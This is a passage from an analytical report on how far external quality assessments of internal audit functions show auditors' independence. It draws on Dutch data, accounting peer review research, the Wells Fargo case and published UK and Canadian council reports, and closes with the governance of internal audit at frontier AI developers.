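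Dutch rules push companies to give internal audit a proper position, and a bad reporting line is quicker to correct than poor audit files. Some auditors are stricter about independence than the Standards require. Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska describe functions that cite independence as a reason to refuse all advisory work.

Hartog's 2018 analysis includes a chart for 2011 to 2013 that appears to show 31 of 35 functions conforming on independence, compared with 34 of 35 in 2018. Assessors in the earlier period were willing to mark functions down on independence, and the functions may then have improved.

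The 2015 survey is of limited help. Among chief audit executives who said they fully conformed with the rule on quality programs, 68 percent reported complete access to the records they needed, compared with about half or fewer in the other groups. But each executive supplied both answers, and O'Loughlin and Swauger acknowledge that the survey can't show whether the quality program causes such differences.

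They also report that more than 40 percent of executives who conformed with that rule reported functionally to a board, against 14 percent of those who did not conform. They seem to have misread their own chart. Its four figures add up to 100 percent, so it seems to cover only executives who report to a board. Of those, 41 percent fully conformed, compared with 37 percent of all executives, which is a much smaller difference.

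The favourable reading is probably right about formal position. Assessors can check a charter and a reporting line reliably enough, and many Dutch functions are unlikely to have serious unnoticed defects there. The reading is much less secure about pressure from managers, because an assessor who follows the rules may never look for it.

A fairly small study could show which of the two readings is right. A separate team would pick 20 functions at random from those that had passed and examine evidence that ordinary assessments often omit, such as pay letters, early drafts of audit plans and confidential accounts from former staff. If 18 percent of passing functions were impaired, the team should find three or four, and would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding none. If the team examined 60 functions and found none impaired, the true share would probably be below 5 percent.

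Providers of preparatory reviews could also compare what they found on independence at the first visit with the later rating. If they published the totals, along with what each function changed in between, readers could see whether clients had moved a reporting line or only reworded a charter. The Dutch authority could also publish why functions postponed their assessments or left its list.

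## Whether ratings are consistent and match later events

A favourable rating can mislead because another assessor might have given a different rating, or because all assessors might have given the same wrong one. Ten assessors who read only the invented company's formal documents would probably agree with one another, but all ten would miss the dropped rebates audit. Agreement between assessors therefore does not prove that their ratings are accurate, and agreement and accuracy need separate evidence.

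There is little evidence on whether internal audit ratings are consistent or match later events. The closest comparison available is the peer review of accounting firms, which researchers have tested more thoroughly.

### Whether another assessor would agree

Published figures on how often two assessors agree about the same internal audit function are hard to find. The Dutch supervisory authority is probably best placed to produce them, since it receives every report and can ask for the supporting file. In its review of 2023, IIA Netherlands counts 34 assessments completed in the year to October, but gives no figure for how often the authority disagreed with an assessor. The authority also invited all the assessing organizations to two round tables that year, mainly to discuss changes to the rules and the Standards. Such meetings may make assessors' judgments more consistent, but they could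 also make the assessors lenient in the same way.

Assessors are likely to disagree somewhat, because the Dutch guidelines let each assessor decide whether to count a single problem, such as the invented company's bonus arrangement, once or twice.

Peer reviews of accounting firms provide indirect evidence. Until 2004, American firms that audited listed companies underwent a review by other accountants every three years, in a program run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). As in external quality assessment, a firm could choose its reviewer, two firms could not review each other, and reviewers relied on interviews and a sample of working papers.

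Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, analysed 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003 and found that reviewers who competed with the reviewed firm gave harsher opinions. They counted a reviewer as a competitor if both firms were national or if they were located within 50 miles of each other. The difference remained after they allowed for the reviewed firm's size, any pending litigation and a few other characteristics. The coefficient of 0.38 in their statistical model implies that a firm with a 45 percent chance of a clean opinion from a non-competitor would have about a 31 percent chance from a competitor. Teams appointed by the AICPA were also harsher, though there were only 14 of them.

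No firm in the study had two reviewers at once, so part of the difference may come from which firms chose which reviewers. Competitors also have a motive to find fault. But Hilary and Lennox read the letters that firms sent in response to their reviews, and none disputed the findings. This suggests that the competitors were reporting real weaknesses, and that other reviewers missed similar ones or left them out. The letters are not conclusive evidence, because a firm had little to gain from a public quarrel with its reviewer.

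Other fields have measured agreement directly. In *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit*, three auditors checked patient records from a chiropractic teaching clinic. On average, any two of them agreed 82 percent of the time on objective items and 70 percent on subjective ones. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, so researchers also calculate a statistic called kappa:

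kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the auditors agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. The clinic's auditors averaged 0.59 on the objective items and 0.44 on the subjective ones. Assessors would probably agree less often on whether a chief audit executive is free from interference than on whether a charter names a reporting line, because the question of interference is much more subjective.

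The correction for chance is especially important for independence because almost every function passes. Suppose two assessors each marked down one function in 44, the Dutch rate for 2019 and 2020, choosing them at random. They would still agree about 95.6 percent of the time. If a study found that real assessors agreed on 96 percent of functions, kappa would be only about 0.1.

### How to measure agreement

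The cheapest test would be to give the same written case to 30 assessors and ask each to grade Standard 7.1. The case could include a charter, two drafts of an audit plan, a pay letter and notes from six interviews. The spread of grades would show how differently assessors judge the same facts. It would not show whether they would have asked for the pay letter themselves, because the researchers would have given it to them.

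To test whether different teams give the same rating, two teams would have to assess the same function without sharing notes. The second visit should follow soon after the first, before the function changes anything, though by then the staff will have practised their answers. The study could draw teams by lot and reverse the order of visits for half the functions, so that this practice would not consistently favour one team.

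A study of this kind could also compare a full assessment with a validated self-assessment. *Testing methods of assessment*, from Australia's health and welfare statistics agency, AIHW, describes a community care pilot that compared self-assessment, verified self-assessment, joint assessment, peer review and outside assessment. It compared them on reliability and validity, which are roughly the two questions here. Only a few of the care agencies in the pilot had an outside assessor, so a version for internal audit would need to plan for more outside assessments.

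A study of 40 ordinary internal audit functions might include only one that assessors would mark down on independence, and kappa would then depend almost entirely on the ratings of that one. The researchers should therefore include some functions with known problems, such as those whose former auditors have described pressure from management, and keep the assessors from knowing which they are.

As a smaller first step, the Dutch authority could remove the grades from 20 completed files and ask a second assessor to grade them. This would measure consistency in scoring but would miss anything the first assessor had not thought to investigate.

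### What happened to accounting firms after their reviews

The research on accounting firms is more encouraging about accuracy. Reviewers could give one of four opinions: clean, unmodified with weaknesses, modified (for serious weaknesses) or adverse (for very serious ones). The AICPA published the opinions, so a firm's clients could react to them. Hilary and Lennox counted how many clients each firm gained and lost in the following 12 months. They included only clients registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, and left out cases in which the accounting firm had resigned.

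| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 (13%) | 29 (6%) |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 (14%) | 70 (14%) |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 (5%) | 12 (29%) |

The pattern held after Hilary and Lennox controlled for firm size, litigation and earlier changes in clients. Opinions were not associated with client gains and losses in the 12 months before publication, so clients were probably not just leaving firms they already knew were weak.

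Clients' reactions show only that they believed the opinions, and clients can be wrong. A better test of accuracy is whether firms with poor opinions had done poor audits. Thirty-three of the 1,001 firms had clients that the SEC pursued over materially misleading accounts. A firm was less likely to be among the 33 if it had a clean opinion, and more likely if it had more weaknesses. The misleading accounts dated from before the reviews, so the opinions matched past failures, but this test doesn't show whether they predicted new ones.

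Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used an insurance company's files to study malpractice claims alleging negligence by accounting firms. They found that peer review findings helped predict the claims, and some types of finding were particularly useful. The findings were also associated with other signs of weak quality control or risky practices at the firms. A claim is only an accusation, but it comes from someone outside the review system who has a reason to look for bad work.

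The peer review program ended anyway after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms instead. Critics described the old reviews as too friendly. Yet Lennox and Pittman, in *Auditing the auditors*, found that the PCAOB used peer review reports to target weaker firms in its first round of inspections, which suggests that the board found the reports informative.

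### How far the comparison carries over to internal audit

The two systems have similar pass rates, but the accounting reports contained more information. If every unmodified opinion counts as a pass, 96 percent of the accounting firms passed. More than half of the passing firms had at least one significant weakness listed in their opinion, and these firms fared worse with clients than those with none. Much of the useful information was therefore in the list of weaknesses, which anyone could read. An internal audit function, by contrast, usually decides who sees its report.

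The comparison is weakest on independence. Reviewers of accounting firms reported 1,125 weaknesses, of which 707 concerned the performance of audits and only 56 concerned independence, integrity and objectivity. In one adverse opinion, reviewers described five of the six audits tested as substandard, a kind of failure that leaves evidence in the files. Because the independence category made up only 5 percent of the weaknesses, the link between opinions and later events could be strong even if reviewers were poor at detecting lost independence. The research supports trusting reviewers who say that working papers are bad, but gives much less support for trusting those who say that nobody pressured the auditors.

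The AICPA also did not let reviewers test audits that were the subject of litigation, which would have hidden some of the worst cases. Hilary and Lennox left out Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, because its review finished as the scandal was beginning, so their figures exclude the best-known audit failure of the period.

About a third of the firms had no SEC-registered clients and had joined the program voluntarily. They received better opinions than firms that had to belong. Hilary and Lennox take this as a sign of higher quality, although firms without such clients may also have had simpler audits. The result bears on the previous section's idea that choosing to have an assessment may be better evidence than passing it.

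Similar research on internal audit would need an outcome to compare with the ratings. For accounting firms, researchers can use corrected accounts and lawsuits, which are public, but when an internal audit function gives in to a manager, there may be no evidence outside the organization. The 2015 survey that O'Loughlin and Swauger analysed includes no such outcome, so it cannot show whether the departments with good quality programs caught more fraud or stood up to more managers.

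### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo received a favourable external assessment, and its regulator later found that one of the bank's senior auditors had lacked independence. From 2013 to 2016, under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of employees opened accounts without customers' permission or broke the rules in other ways. In March 2016, six months before the scandal became national news, internal audit rated the retail bank's account-opening controls effective.

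The bank's auditors hired PwC for an external quality assessment in 2017. *Recommended Decision* (McNeil, 2022), a judge's report on charges against the chief auditor, David Julian, records that PwC gave the function "generally conforms", the highest grade at the time. PwC also found that the function had no formal procedure for telling the board or senior management when its independence was impaired, though it might tell them informally. McNeil cites this gap as evidence that the function did not conform with the IIA's standards. The judge and PwC drew different conclusions from the same finding, and a reader who saw only the grade would not have known about it.

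The finding on independence concerned Paul McLinko, who was in charge of auditing the retail bank. In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the head of the agency that regulates national banks concluded that he had recklessly failed to stay independent of that business. Much of the evidence was in emails. McLinko wanted the retail bank's managers to "consider us more of a partner" and promised them no surprises in reports to board committees. He told the business's risk officer what he had discussed with the regulator, and the risk officer's changes to a draft audit report appeared in the final version.

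The formal reporting lines would not have shown an assessor any of this. Julian reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and, for administrative matters, to the chief executive, as the IIA recommends. The audit charter itself described internal audit as a business partner. One bank examiner testified that auditors should be partners of the company but not of the business they are auditing. An assessor could check this only by looking at how the auditors dealt with that business.

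Still, PwC's rating may have been right for the function it assessed. The regulator's finding covers 2013 to 2016, while PwC used information available up to 30 June 2017, and Julian had taken McLinko off the retail audits in September 2016. The bank's previous assessment, in 2012, would be a better test of whether ratings predict trouble. McNeil's section on the assessments mentions the improvements called for in 2012 but does not give the rating.

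The OCC also judged the auditors by its own rules for banks, which are stricter than the IIA's standards. Julian and McLinko argued that only the IIA's standards should apply, but the Comptroller rejected this, calling those standards a "baseline". An internal audit function could therefore conform with the IIA's standards and still break the OCC's rules.

No court has ruled on the finding. Both men appealed, and the OCC settled with them in April 2025, cutting McLinko's penalty from $1.5 million to $50,000 and Julian's from $7 million to $100,000 (OCC, 2025). McLinko's lawyers maintain that he did nothing wrong. American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* reports that Julian accuses the OCC of using him to distract from its own mistakes. The article quotes a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner blamed management and said that audit coverage was not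 the failure.

Julian's accusation has some basis. The OCC acknowledged in its *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* that its team had received the bank's reports on sales-related complaints since at least early 2010, and that its records did not show examiners investigating the root cause. That gave the OCC a reason to blame the auditors. But whatever the OCC's motives, the emails show a closer relationship with the audited business than most outside readers would want.

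An assessor, who typically spends one or two weeks on site, cannot fairly be expected to find everything that the regulator found. The hearing lasted 38 days and covered more than 3,000 exhibits. But an assessor who asked for drafts of retail audit reports while McLinko was in charge, compared them with the final versions, and asked who had made the changes might have come across the risk officer's edits.

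Wells Fargo's auditors may not have been unusual. Britain's Chartered IIA told its members in *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) recommends fining Wells Fargo's Chief Auditor $7m* that the function described in McNeil's report would be "alarmingly familiar to most of us".

### Two United Nations bodies

Assessors sometimes find problems with independence, as in the 2018 Dutch case of a chief audit executive who had other duties. They can also raise the subject without lowering the rating. The IIA's *Internal Audit External Quality Assessment* (2022) of the UN Development Programme rated the audit office "generally conforms" but advised it to consider further developing its independence, oversight and governance. This advice is the part of the report most useful to a reader interested in independence, although it is more a warning than a finding of failure, since the report cited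 growing scrutiny of the office rather than a particular incident.

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) seems at first to be an opposite case. The Joint Inspection Unit (2018), which inspects UN organizations, concluded that the office's internal auditors had "the required independence". UNOPS's investments in housing and other infrastructure then ran into serious trouble. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, a company that received UNOPS money built none of the homes it had promised, and the accounting firm KPMG found in a review that UNOPS had bypassed its own checks.

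This does not show that the inspectors were wrong about the auditors. The 2018 review was not an external quality assessment, and the failures that U4 describes were in investment decisions and risk management. An organization with fully independent auditors can still make bad investments, particularly if its managers ignore advice. The auditors later assessed their own independence, and UNOPS (2024) reports that all the resulting recommendations had been carried out. Those recommendations evidently identified something to improve, but they are not a finding that the auditors lacked independence.

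### Why known failures cannot give an error rate

Even a long list of cases like Wells Fargo would not show how often ratings are wrong. Suppose 930 of 1,000 assessed functions pass, and investigators later find that 50 of the 1,000 lacked independence. If the ratings contained no information at all, about 46 or 47 of those 50 would still have passed. More than nine in ten of the compromised functions would then have had favourable ratings, but this would only reflect the overall pass rate of 93% and would not prove that assessors are systematically fooled.

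If only 25 of the 50 compromised functions had passed, the ratings would be quite useful, because about 3 percent of the functions that passed would turn out to be compromised, compared with 36 percent of those that did not. Newspapers could still report 25 cases in which a compromised function had passed.

A researcher needs to know what happened to functions with good ratings and to those with poor ones, including functions that never made the news, to tell these situations apart. Successes are especially hard to count because people outside the organization may not hear about them. For example, an assessor might persuade a board to stop letting the chief financial officer decide the chief audit executive's bonus, and the change might never become public, while a failure at a large bank produces thousands of pages of public evidence.

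A regulator that examines the auditors' work for its own purposes could collect the missing data. The U.S. Department of Labor did part of this in *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits*, which examined accountants' audits of benefit plans and listed the deficient ones, along with peer review information. A full comparison would also need that information for the sound audits.

The OCC already has some of the data needed to check external assessments of internal audit. It rated Wells Fargo's auditors in annual examinations and presumably has similar ratings for other large banks. It could compare these ratings with the banks' external assessments and publish the totals without naming anyone. The examiners' ratings would be an imperfect standard, since the OCC itself was slow to act on the sales complaints. The most informative cases would be those where the examiners and assessors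 disagreed, and for these the OCC could review the emails and draft reports.

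## How outsiders use these assessments now

Most people outside an organization never see its external quality assessment. The assessor reports to the board, and the organization decides how much to tell anyone else. Financial auditors and bank supervisors have more access, and they evaluate internal audit themselves rather than relying on the rating alone. Other readers lack their powers but can ask many of the same questions.

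### Who sees the report

In its January 2026 report on Edmonton's city auditor, the IIA calls the contents confidential. The city may give the report to its external auditor but needs written consent from the IIA's assessment service to give it to any other third party. Yet the full report is on the city's website. A company that refuses to share a report because it is confidential should therefore be able to say whether it has asked for consent.

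Outsiders who do get hold of a report rely on it at their own risk. CIPFA, the public finance institute, assessed the internal auditors of Rotherham council in northern England in *External Quality Assessment of Conformance to the Global Internal Audit Standards*. It wrote the report solely for the council and the internal audit function's clients, and it disclaims all liability to third parties.

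The Dutch supervisory authority receives every full report but must keep it confidential. Under the regulations of IIA Netherlands (2024), everyone who handles the reports signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the institute publishes results only as totals that nobody can trace to an organization, sector or assessor. The regulations list financial supervisors and the external accountant among internal audit's stakeholders, but do not require anyone to send them the report.

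Outsiders can consult the public list of organizations with a positive assessment, but it doesn't show how the assessor graded each internal audit function's independence. A missing name could mean that the function failed, postponed its assessment or is not yet due for one.

Local councils are a good source of full reports, because many publish their committee papers.

### What three published reports reveal

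Rotherham, Edmonton and Kent have published reports on assessments against the 2024 Standards. All three functions received a favourable overall rating, but their grades for Standard 7.1, on organizational independence, were all different.

| | Rotherham | Edmonton | Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | CIPFA | The IIA | John Chesshire |
| Form | Full assessment | Full assessment | Validated self-assessment |
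| Overall rating | Generally conforms (highest of three) | General achievement (second of four) | General achievement (second of four) |
| Standard 7.1 | Partial | Full | General |
| Main comment on independence | Head of internal audit also handles whistleblowing and anti-fraud work | Annual confirmation, charter and private meetings are in place | Charter should be clearer about the head's counter-fraud duties |

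Rotherham's report contains the most information about independence. The head of internal audit was responsible for the council's anti-fraud policy and training, was one of four whistleblowing officers, and had investigated some of the cases. CIPFA concluded that the team's heavy involvement in these matters "compromises its ability to give independent assurance" on them. It found some safeguards, such as separate reporting of whistleblowing cases by the head of legal services, but wanted the charter to document them.

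CIPFA gave this finding high priority, which it reserves for significant issues that need urgent correction. Yet it graded the function "generally conforms" overall, which it defines as conformance with "only minor deviations". The report also describes the function as independently positioned, so a reader who saw only that description would miss the problem.

Rotherham also received a partial grade on Principle 5 (confidentiality) because it had no formal agreement with the outside provider of its IT audits. Under the Dutch scoring table, two partial grades among the first twelve principles would normally reduce the overall rating to partial achievement.

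The finding on independence became less prominent in the council's later papers. Ivens (2026), in *Internal Audit Charter, Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement Programme*, told the audit committee on the first page that the result was CIPFA's highest classification, and mentioned the problem with independence on the fifth. Ivens is the head of internal audit, and the finding was about Ivens's own roles. The full report was attached for committee members to read.

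The passage on the external quality assessment in Rotherham Metropolitan Borough Council's *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* gives only the overall result and mentions an action plan. A separate section on independence describes the head of internal audit's extra roles and says another local authority will review the whistleblowing and anti-fraud arrangements. Someone who looked up only the rating would miss both the extra roles and the planned review.

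That section also describes safeguards that may not reassure an outsider. A member of the internal audit team reviews the anti-fraud policy and reports the results to the head of internal audit, who is responsible for the policy. The senior officer responsible for the council's finances agrees the scope of each fraud investigation and reviews the draft report. This officer is a check on the head of internal audit but also has influence over any investigation that involves the finance department.

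The IIA used only three sentences to support its finding that Edmonton fully conforms with Standard 7.1. It wrote that the city auditor confirms independence every year, that the charter sets out the reporting relationships, and that the audit committee offers private meetings. It did not mention pay, dismissal or interference. The assessors interviewed committee members and the external auditors, so they may have asked about these subjects and found nothing wrong, but a reader cannot tell whether they did.

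The only improvement that the IIA recommended in Edmonton also bears on independence. Feedback showed that stakeholders were unclear about how the auditors chose what to audit. The city auditor agreed to seek input on the annual plan from the city manager and the deputy city managers, and to explain the choices for 2027 to the executive team. The invented company's rebates audit disappeared from the plan during a similar consultation. A reader could compare Edmonton's 2027 plan with earlier ones and ask about any high-risk subjects that are no longer included.

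The assessors of Kent and Rotherham both commented on the head of internal audit's work against fraud but gave different grades. Both grades may be right, since Rotherham's head also had a whistleblowing role and Kent already had outside assurance from a recent peer review. The reports do not contain enough detail to rule out that CIPFA was simply stricter.

Assessors are familiar with the subject of extra roles. The IIA's *Insights to Quality* (2025) discusses recording extra roles, such as investigations and whistleblowing, in the charter. But none of the three reports' comments on Standard 7.1 mentions a manager who tried to influence an audit.

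The Kent report, which Smith reproduces, also includes anonymous interview comments. One person said the auditors "push back when it is right to do so". Another said the auditors tended to stay quiet in audit committee meetings and that members sometimes had to ask for their opinion. These remarks bear more directly on independence than a charter does, but they are too short to settle whether the auditors are independent.

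### How financial auditors decide what to use

An accounting firm that audits a company's financial statements can sometimes save time by using internal audit's work, such as its tests of whether payments had the required approval. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules for this in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013).

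ISA 610 never obliges external auditors to use internal audit's work. If they want to, they must first evaluate:

- how far the function's position in the organization, and its policies, support the auditors' objectivity
- how competent the function is
- whether it works in a systematic and disciplined way, including quality control

If the function falls short on any of these, the external auditor must not use its work. The IAASB also says that high competence cannot compensate for inadequate support for objectivity. In an overall quality rating, strengths in some areas can offset weaknesses in others, as Rotherham's shows.

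The external auditor judges objectivity by considering whom the internal audit function reports to, whether it has operational duties, and whether the board oversees employment decisions about the function, such as pay policy. The auditor also considers any restrictions on the function's work and whether professional rules bind its staff. If the function reports to management, the auditor must treat this as a significant threat to objectivity unless other safeguards reduce it enough. At the invented company, the auditor could find this way that the chief financial officer controls the chief audit executive's bonus.

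The IAASB mentions external quality assessments only under quality control, as something that professional bodies may require, and not among the objectivity factors. A favourable assessment can therefore help show that the internal audit function is disciplined. The report may also contain useful facts about the function's independence, but the external auditor must still evaluate those facts and document the conclusion.

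The external auditor must also test the work itself by reading the relevant internal audit reports, checking that the evidence supports the conclusions and repeating some of the procedures. If the internal auditors checked 60 payments for approval, the external auditor might repeat ten of those checks and use the rest. For a difficult estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay, the external auditor must make the significant judgments and do more of the work directly. The weaker the support for internal audit's objectivity, the less of its work the external auditor may use.

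External auditors can also have internal audit staff work under their supervision, where the law allows it. They must first get the organization's written agreement not to intervene in that work, and the internal auditors must agree in writing to report any threat to their objectivity.

These rules are strict partly because the external auditor is solely responsible for the opinion on the accounts. A favourable quality assessment would not excuse an auditor who had relied on poor work.

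The PCAOB's standard AS 2605 also requires external auditors of listed companies in the United States to assess the internal audit function's "competence and objectivity" (as quoted by the IIA) in light of how they intend to use its work. In August, the IIA (2026) asked the PCAOB to make conformance with the IIA's Standards the benchmark for evaluating internal audit, and to recognize an external quality assessment as a basis for the evaluation. The PCAOB had not listed the use of internal auditors among its possible priorities.

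The IIA argues that the current criteria are subjective and that clearer ones would reduce duplicated work. It sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the change, but a common benchmark could make auditors' decisions more consistent. However, auditors might look only at the overall rating. In Rotherham's case, they would see "generally conforms" and miss the finding most relevant to objectivity. Requiring auditors to read the grade and comments for Standard 7.1 would reduce this risk.

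The external auditor must tell the board or its audit committee how it plans to use internal audit's work. An outsider with access to the committee can therefore ask what the auditor decided and why. If the auditor rejected the work because it doubted internal audit's objectivity, that is a serious warning. But the auditor may have had a harmless reason, such as internal audit having worked mainly on subjects unrelated to the accounts that year.

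Bank supervisors also evaluate internal audit functions themselves. The OCC, for example, examined Wells Fargo's internal auditors every year and judged them by its own rules. A supervisor that returns every year can follow up on a doubtful answer, but a quality assessor may not return for five years.

### How to read a full report

A reader should check eight things, and the last column lists answers that should lower confidence in the function's independence.

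| Item | What to find out | What should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Who tested the files and drafted the conclusions | The function did, and the outsider repeated little of the work |
| Date | When fieldwork ended, and which edition of the Standards applied | Fieldwork ended several years ago, or the assessor used the 2017 edition |
| Scope | Whose audits the assessor read, and whom the assessor interviewed | The sample included no audits of this organization, or the assessor did not interview the audit committee chair |
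| Assessor's other work | Past, current and planned contracts, including preparatory reviews | The firm has other business with the organization, or the report has no statement on conflicts |
| Standard 7.1 | The grade and the comments beside it | The grade is partial or worse, or the comments cite only documents |
| Documented exceptions | Which essential conditions the parties dropped, and what replaced them | Nothing replaced them, or a manager controls the replacement |
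| Action plan | Who must do what, and by when | Deadlines have passed, or the only action is to reword the charter |
| Changes since | New people, duties or reporting lines | The chief audit executive left without a clear explanation, or took on operational duties |

These items should not be added up into a score, because a recent, full assessment by an assessor with no conflicts can still contain a partial grade for Standard 7.1, and that grade matters more than good answers on the other items. A reader with only ten minutes should start with that grade and its comments.

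A report's label may not show whether the review was a full assessment or a validation of the function's self-assessment. CIPFA calls its work at Rotherham a full assessment, but in one place refers to "this validation review", and the documents it examined included the function's self-assessment. A reader could ask whether CIPFA graded each standard independently or started from the function's grades.

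The scope of an assessment needs care when several organizations share an internal audit service. Kent's auditors also work for other bodies, including a fire service and Canterbury Cathedral. Chesshire sampled files across these clients, and explains that the sample may include none of a particular authority's audits when a provider has many clients. He thinks the authority can still accept the conclusion if the provider works the same way for every client.

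That is reasonable for working papers but less so for independence, because each client has its own managers and audit committee. Chesshire partly dealt with this by interviewing three people at each of five organizations, including the audit committee chair.

The documented exceptions may appear under another name. In British local government, CIPFA's governance code replaces the IIA's essential conditions, so the relevant grade is the one for the code's provision on organizational independence. Rotherham only partially conformed with that provision. The assessor also found that the audit committee chair contributed to the head of internal audit's performance review, although the committee's terms of reference did not mention this duty.

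Published action plans can be too brief to be useful. According to Smith, three of Kent's four actions on the audit charter were complete by May 2026 and the fourth was in progress. The published summary does not describe the actions, so a reader cannot tell whether the unfinished one concerns the head's counter-fraud duties.

Rotherham Metropolitan Borough Council revised its charter in March 2026 and planned the review by another authority for the financial year ending in March 2027. Anyone reading the assessment now should ask whether the review has taken place and what it found. Knowing whether the council will repeat it would also help, because the conflict will last as long as the head of internal audit keeps the extra roles.

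A reader can check for later changes by comparing the names in the assessment report with those in the latest annual report. Kent's head of internal audit was interim at the time of the assessment. If the council has since made a permanent appointment, the audit committee's part in that decision would be newer evidence about independence than anything in the assessment report.

### When only a one-line statement is available

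Many outsiders will see only a statement like UNICEF's that its internal audit "generally conforms". They cannot check most of the eight items from this alone, so they should first find out what the statement refers to.

An external quality assessment may cover a firm that supplies internal audit to other organizations. International Accounting Bulletin's *Azets Risk Assurance team secures External Quality Assessment rating* reports a top rating for one such firm. The rating might reassure a client about the firm's methods, but the client's own managers could still restrict what the firm audits. MIAA, another provider, has a summary of its assessment for local authorities that have not yet had an individual one. Each client's function still needs its own assessment.

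A statement about an audit function's conformance with the Standards may also leave out that the external assessment has not yet taken place. Tendring District Council disclosed this. Its audit committee heard that the auditors had continued to work in accordance with the principles of the Standards, but that nobody could confirm full conformance until the external assessment was complete.

The reader's next step is to look for a fuller version. A council's annual report may contain one line on the result while the whole assessment is in its committee papers, as at Rotherham. For a Dutch organization, the public list can confirm a positive result. A private company may have published nothing else, in which case the reader will have to ask.

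A company can answer these questions without handing over the report, though it may need the assessor's consent to disclose some of the answers:

1. Who carried out the assessment, what other work do they do for the company, and did they validate a self-assessment?
2. When did fieldwork end, and did it cover this company's own audits?
3. What was the grade for Standard 7.1, and what did the assessor write beside it?
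4. Which essential conditions have the board and management agreed to drop, and what replaced them?
5. Which actions on independence are still open, and what has changed since the assessment?

The audit committee chair is the best person to ask about the assessment, because the chief audit executive was its subject and managers may have caused any problem with independence. If the company will not disclose the grade for Standard 7.1, the reader should treat the company's statement about the assessment as evidence that one probably took place and that the overall result was favourable. The statement should hardly change the reader's estimate of whether the auditors are independent.

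## What an assessment could show about an AI developer

Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have started to build internal audit functions, but none of the leading developers appears to have published an external quality assessment of its function. Outsiders could use such an assessment to judge whether a company's auditors answer to its board, but they would learn very little from it about whether the company's models are safe.

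### What developers disclose

OpenAI is still building its internal audit function "from the ground up", according to its undated job advertisement *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*. The work covers ordinary technology risks as well as AI risks, including how the company governs its models, where its data comes from and how humans oversee its systems. The successful applicant will support reporting to executives, regulators and the board, but OpenAI does not state whom the head of audit answers to. The careers page lists the job under Finance, which could mean that the head of audit reports administratively to the chief financial officer, or only that the website has few categories.

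In a job advertisement, OpenAI says it wants its auditors to build "trusted partnerships" with management while preserving their independence. Wells Fargo's auditors also wanted to be partners of the business they audited, and the regulator later counted this against them. But companies write job advertisements to attract applicants, so neither the talk of partnership nor the promise of independence is strong evidence. OpenAI does not mention the IIA's Standards or an external assessment in this advertisement or in *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*. In the latter, it values the Certified Internal Auditor designation but does not require it.

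Anthropic had a head of internal audit before it listed its shares, and its *Head of IT SOX* advertises a job under that person. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The person hired will design and implement controls on the computer systems used for that reporting, test controls, and report on compliance to management, the board and the audit committee. An assessor should ask who tests the controls this person designed, because the IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about their own recent work. The job concerns financial reporting, and Anthropic does not mention model safety, the Standards or an external assessment in the advertisement.

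Anthropic's ownership structure also affects what "reporting to the board" means. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The chief executive sits on the board and the president chairs it. An auditor who reports to the full board therefore reports partly to senior managers, so an outsider should ask about the audit committee instead.

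Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November for a listing on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but that rule does not apply on Nasdaq.

Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, discloses more about the board's role. Under the charter in Alphabet's *Audit Committee*, the committee reviews the appointment of the internal audit executive, and its chair meets that executive separately at least once a quarter. The IIA regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. However, the Standards expect a board to authorize the appointment, which is a stronger role than reviewing it.

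Alphabet (2026) reports in its annual statement to shareholders that it set up a second committee in October for regulatory and operational risks that the audit committee used to oversee. Under its charter (Alphabet, *Risk and Compliance Committee*), the new committee periodically reviews with management whether the company has suitable staff and resources for its work on risk. An assessor would need to find out which committee receives internal audit reports about AI, and whether the auditors can speak privately to both committees.

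The public information on Microsoft comes from weaker sources. *Group Audit Manager*, a Microsoft advertisement reposted on a jobs site, calls for audit work that follows the IIA's standards. The Org's *Julia Charter*, a profile on a website of company organization charts, describes a chief audit and risk executive who reports to the audit committee and leads a team that also manages risk and compliance. If that is accurate, an assessor would have to examine the safeguards for the extra duties. If Microsoft adopted the Standards more than five years ago, an outsider should already have assessed the function at least once, so a customer or investor can ask for the result.

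### Two proposals for internal audit at AI developers

The case for internal audit at AI developers comes mainly from Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Schuett uses the IIA's Three Lines Model, which divides the work of managing risk. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and sell the models. The second would be specialists, such as a safety team, who support and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board how well the other two are working.

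Schuett expects three benefits from internal auditors, who could find risk management practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. But at Rotherham council, the head of internal audit's role in whistleblowing cases was one reason the assessor gave only a partial grade for organizational independence. An AI developer could let auditors receive whistleblowers' reports, but someone else would then have to review how the auditors handled them.

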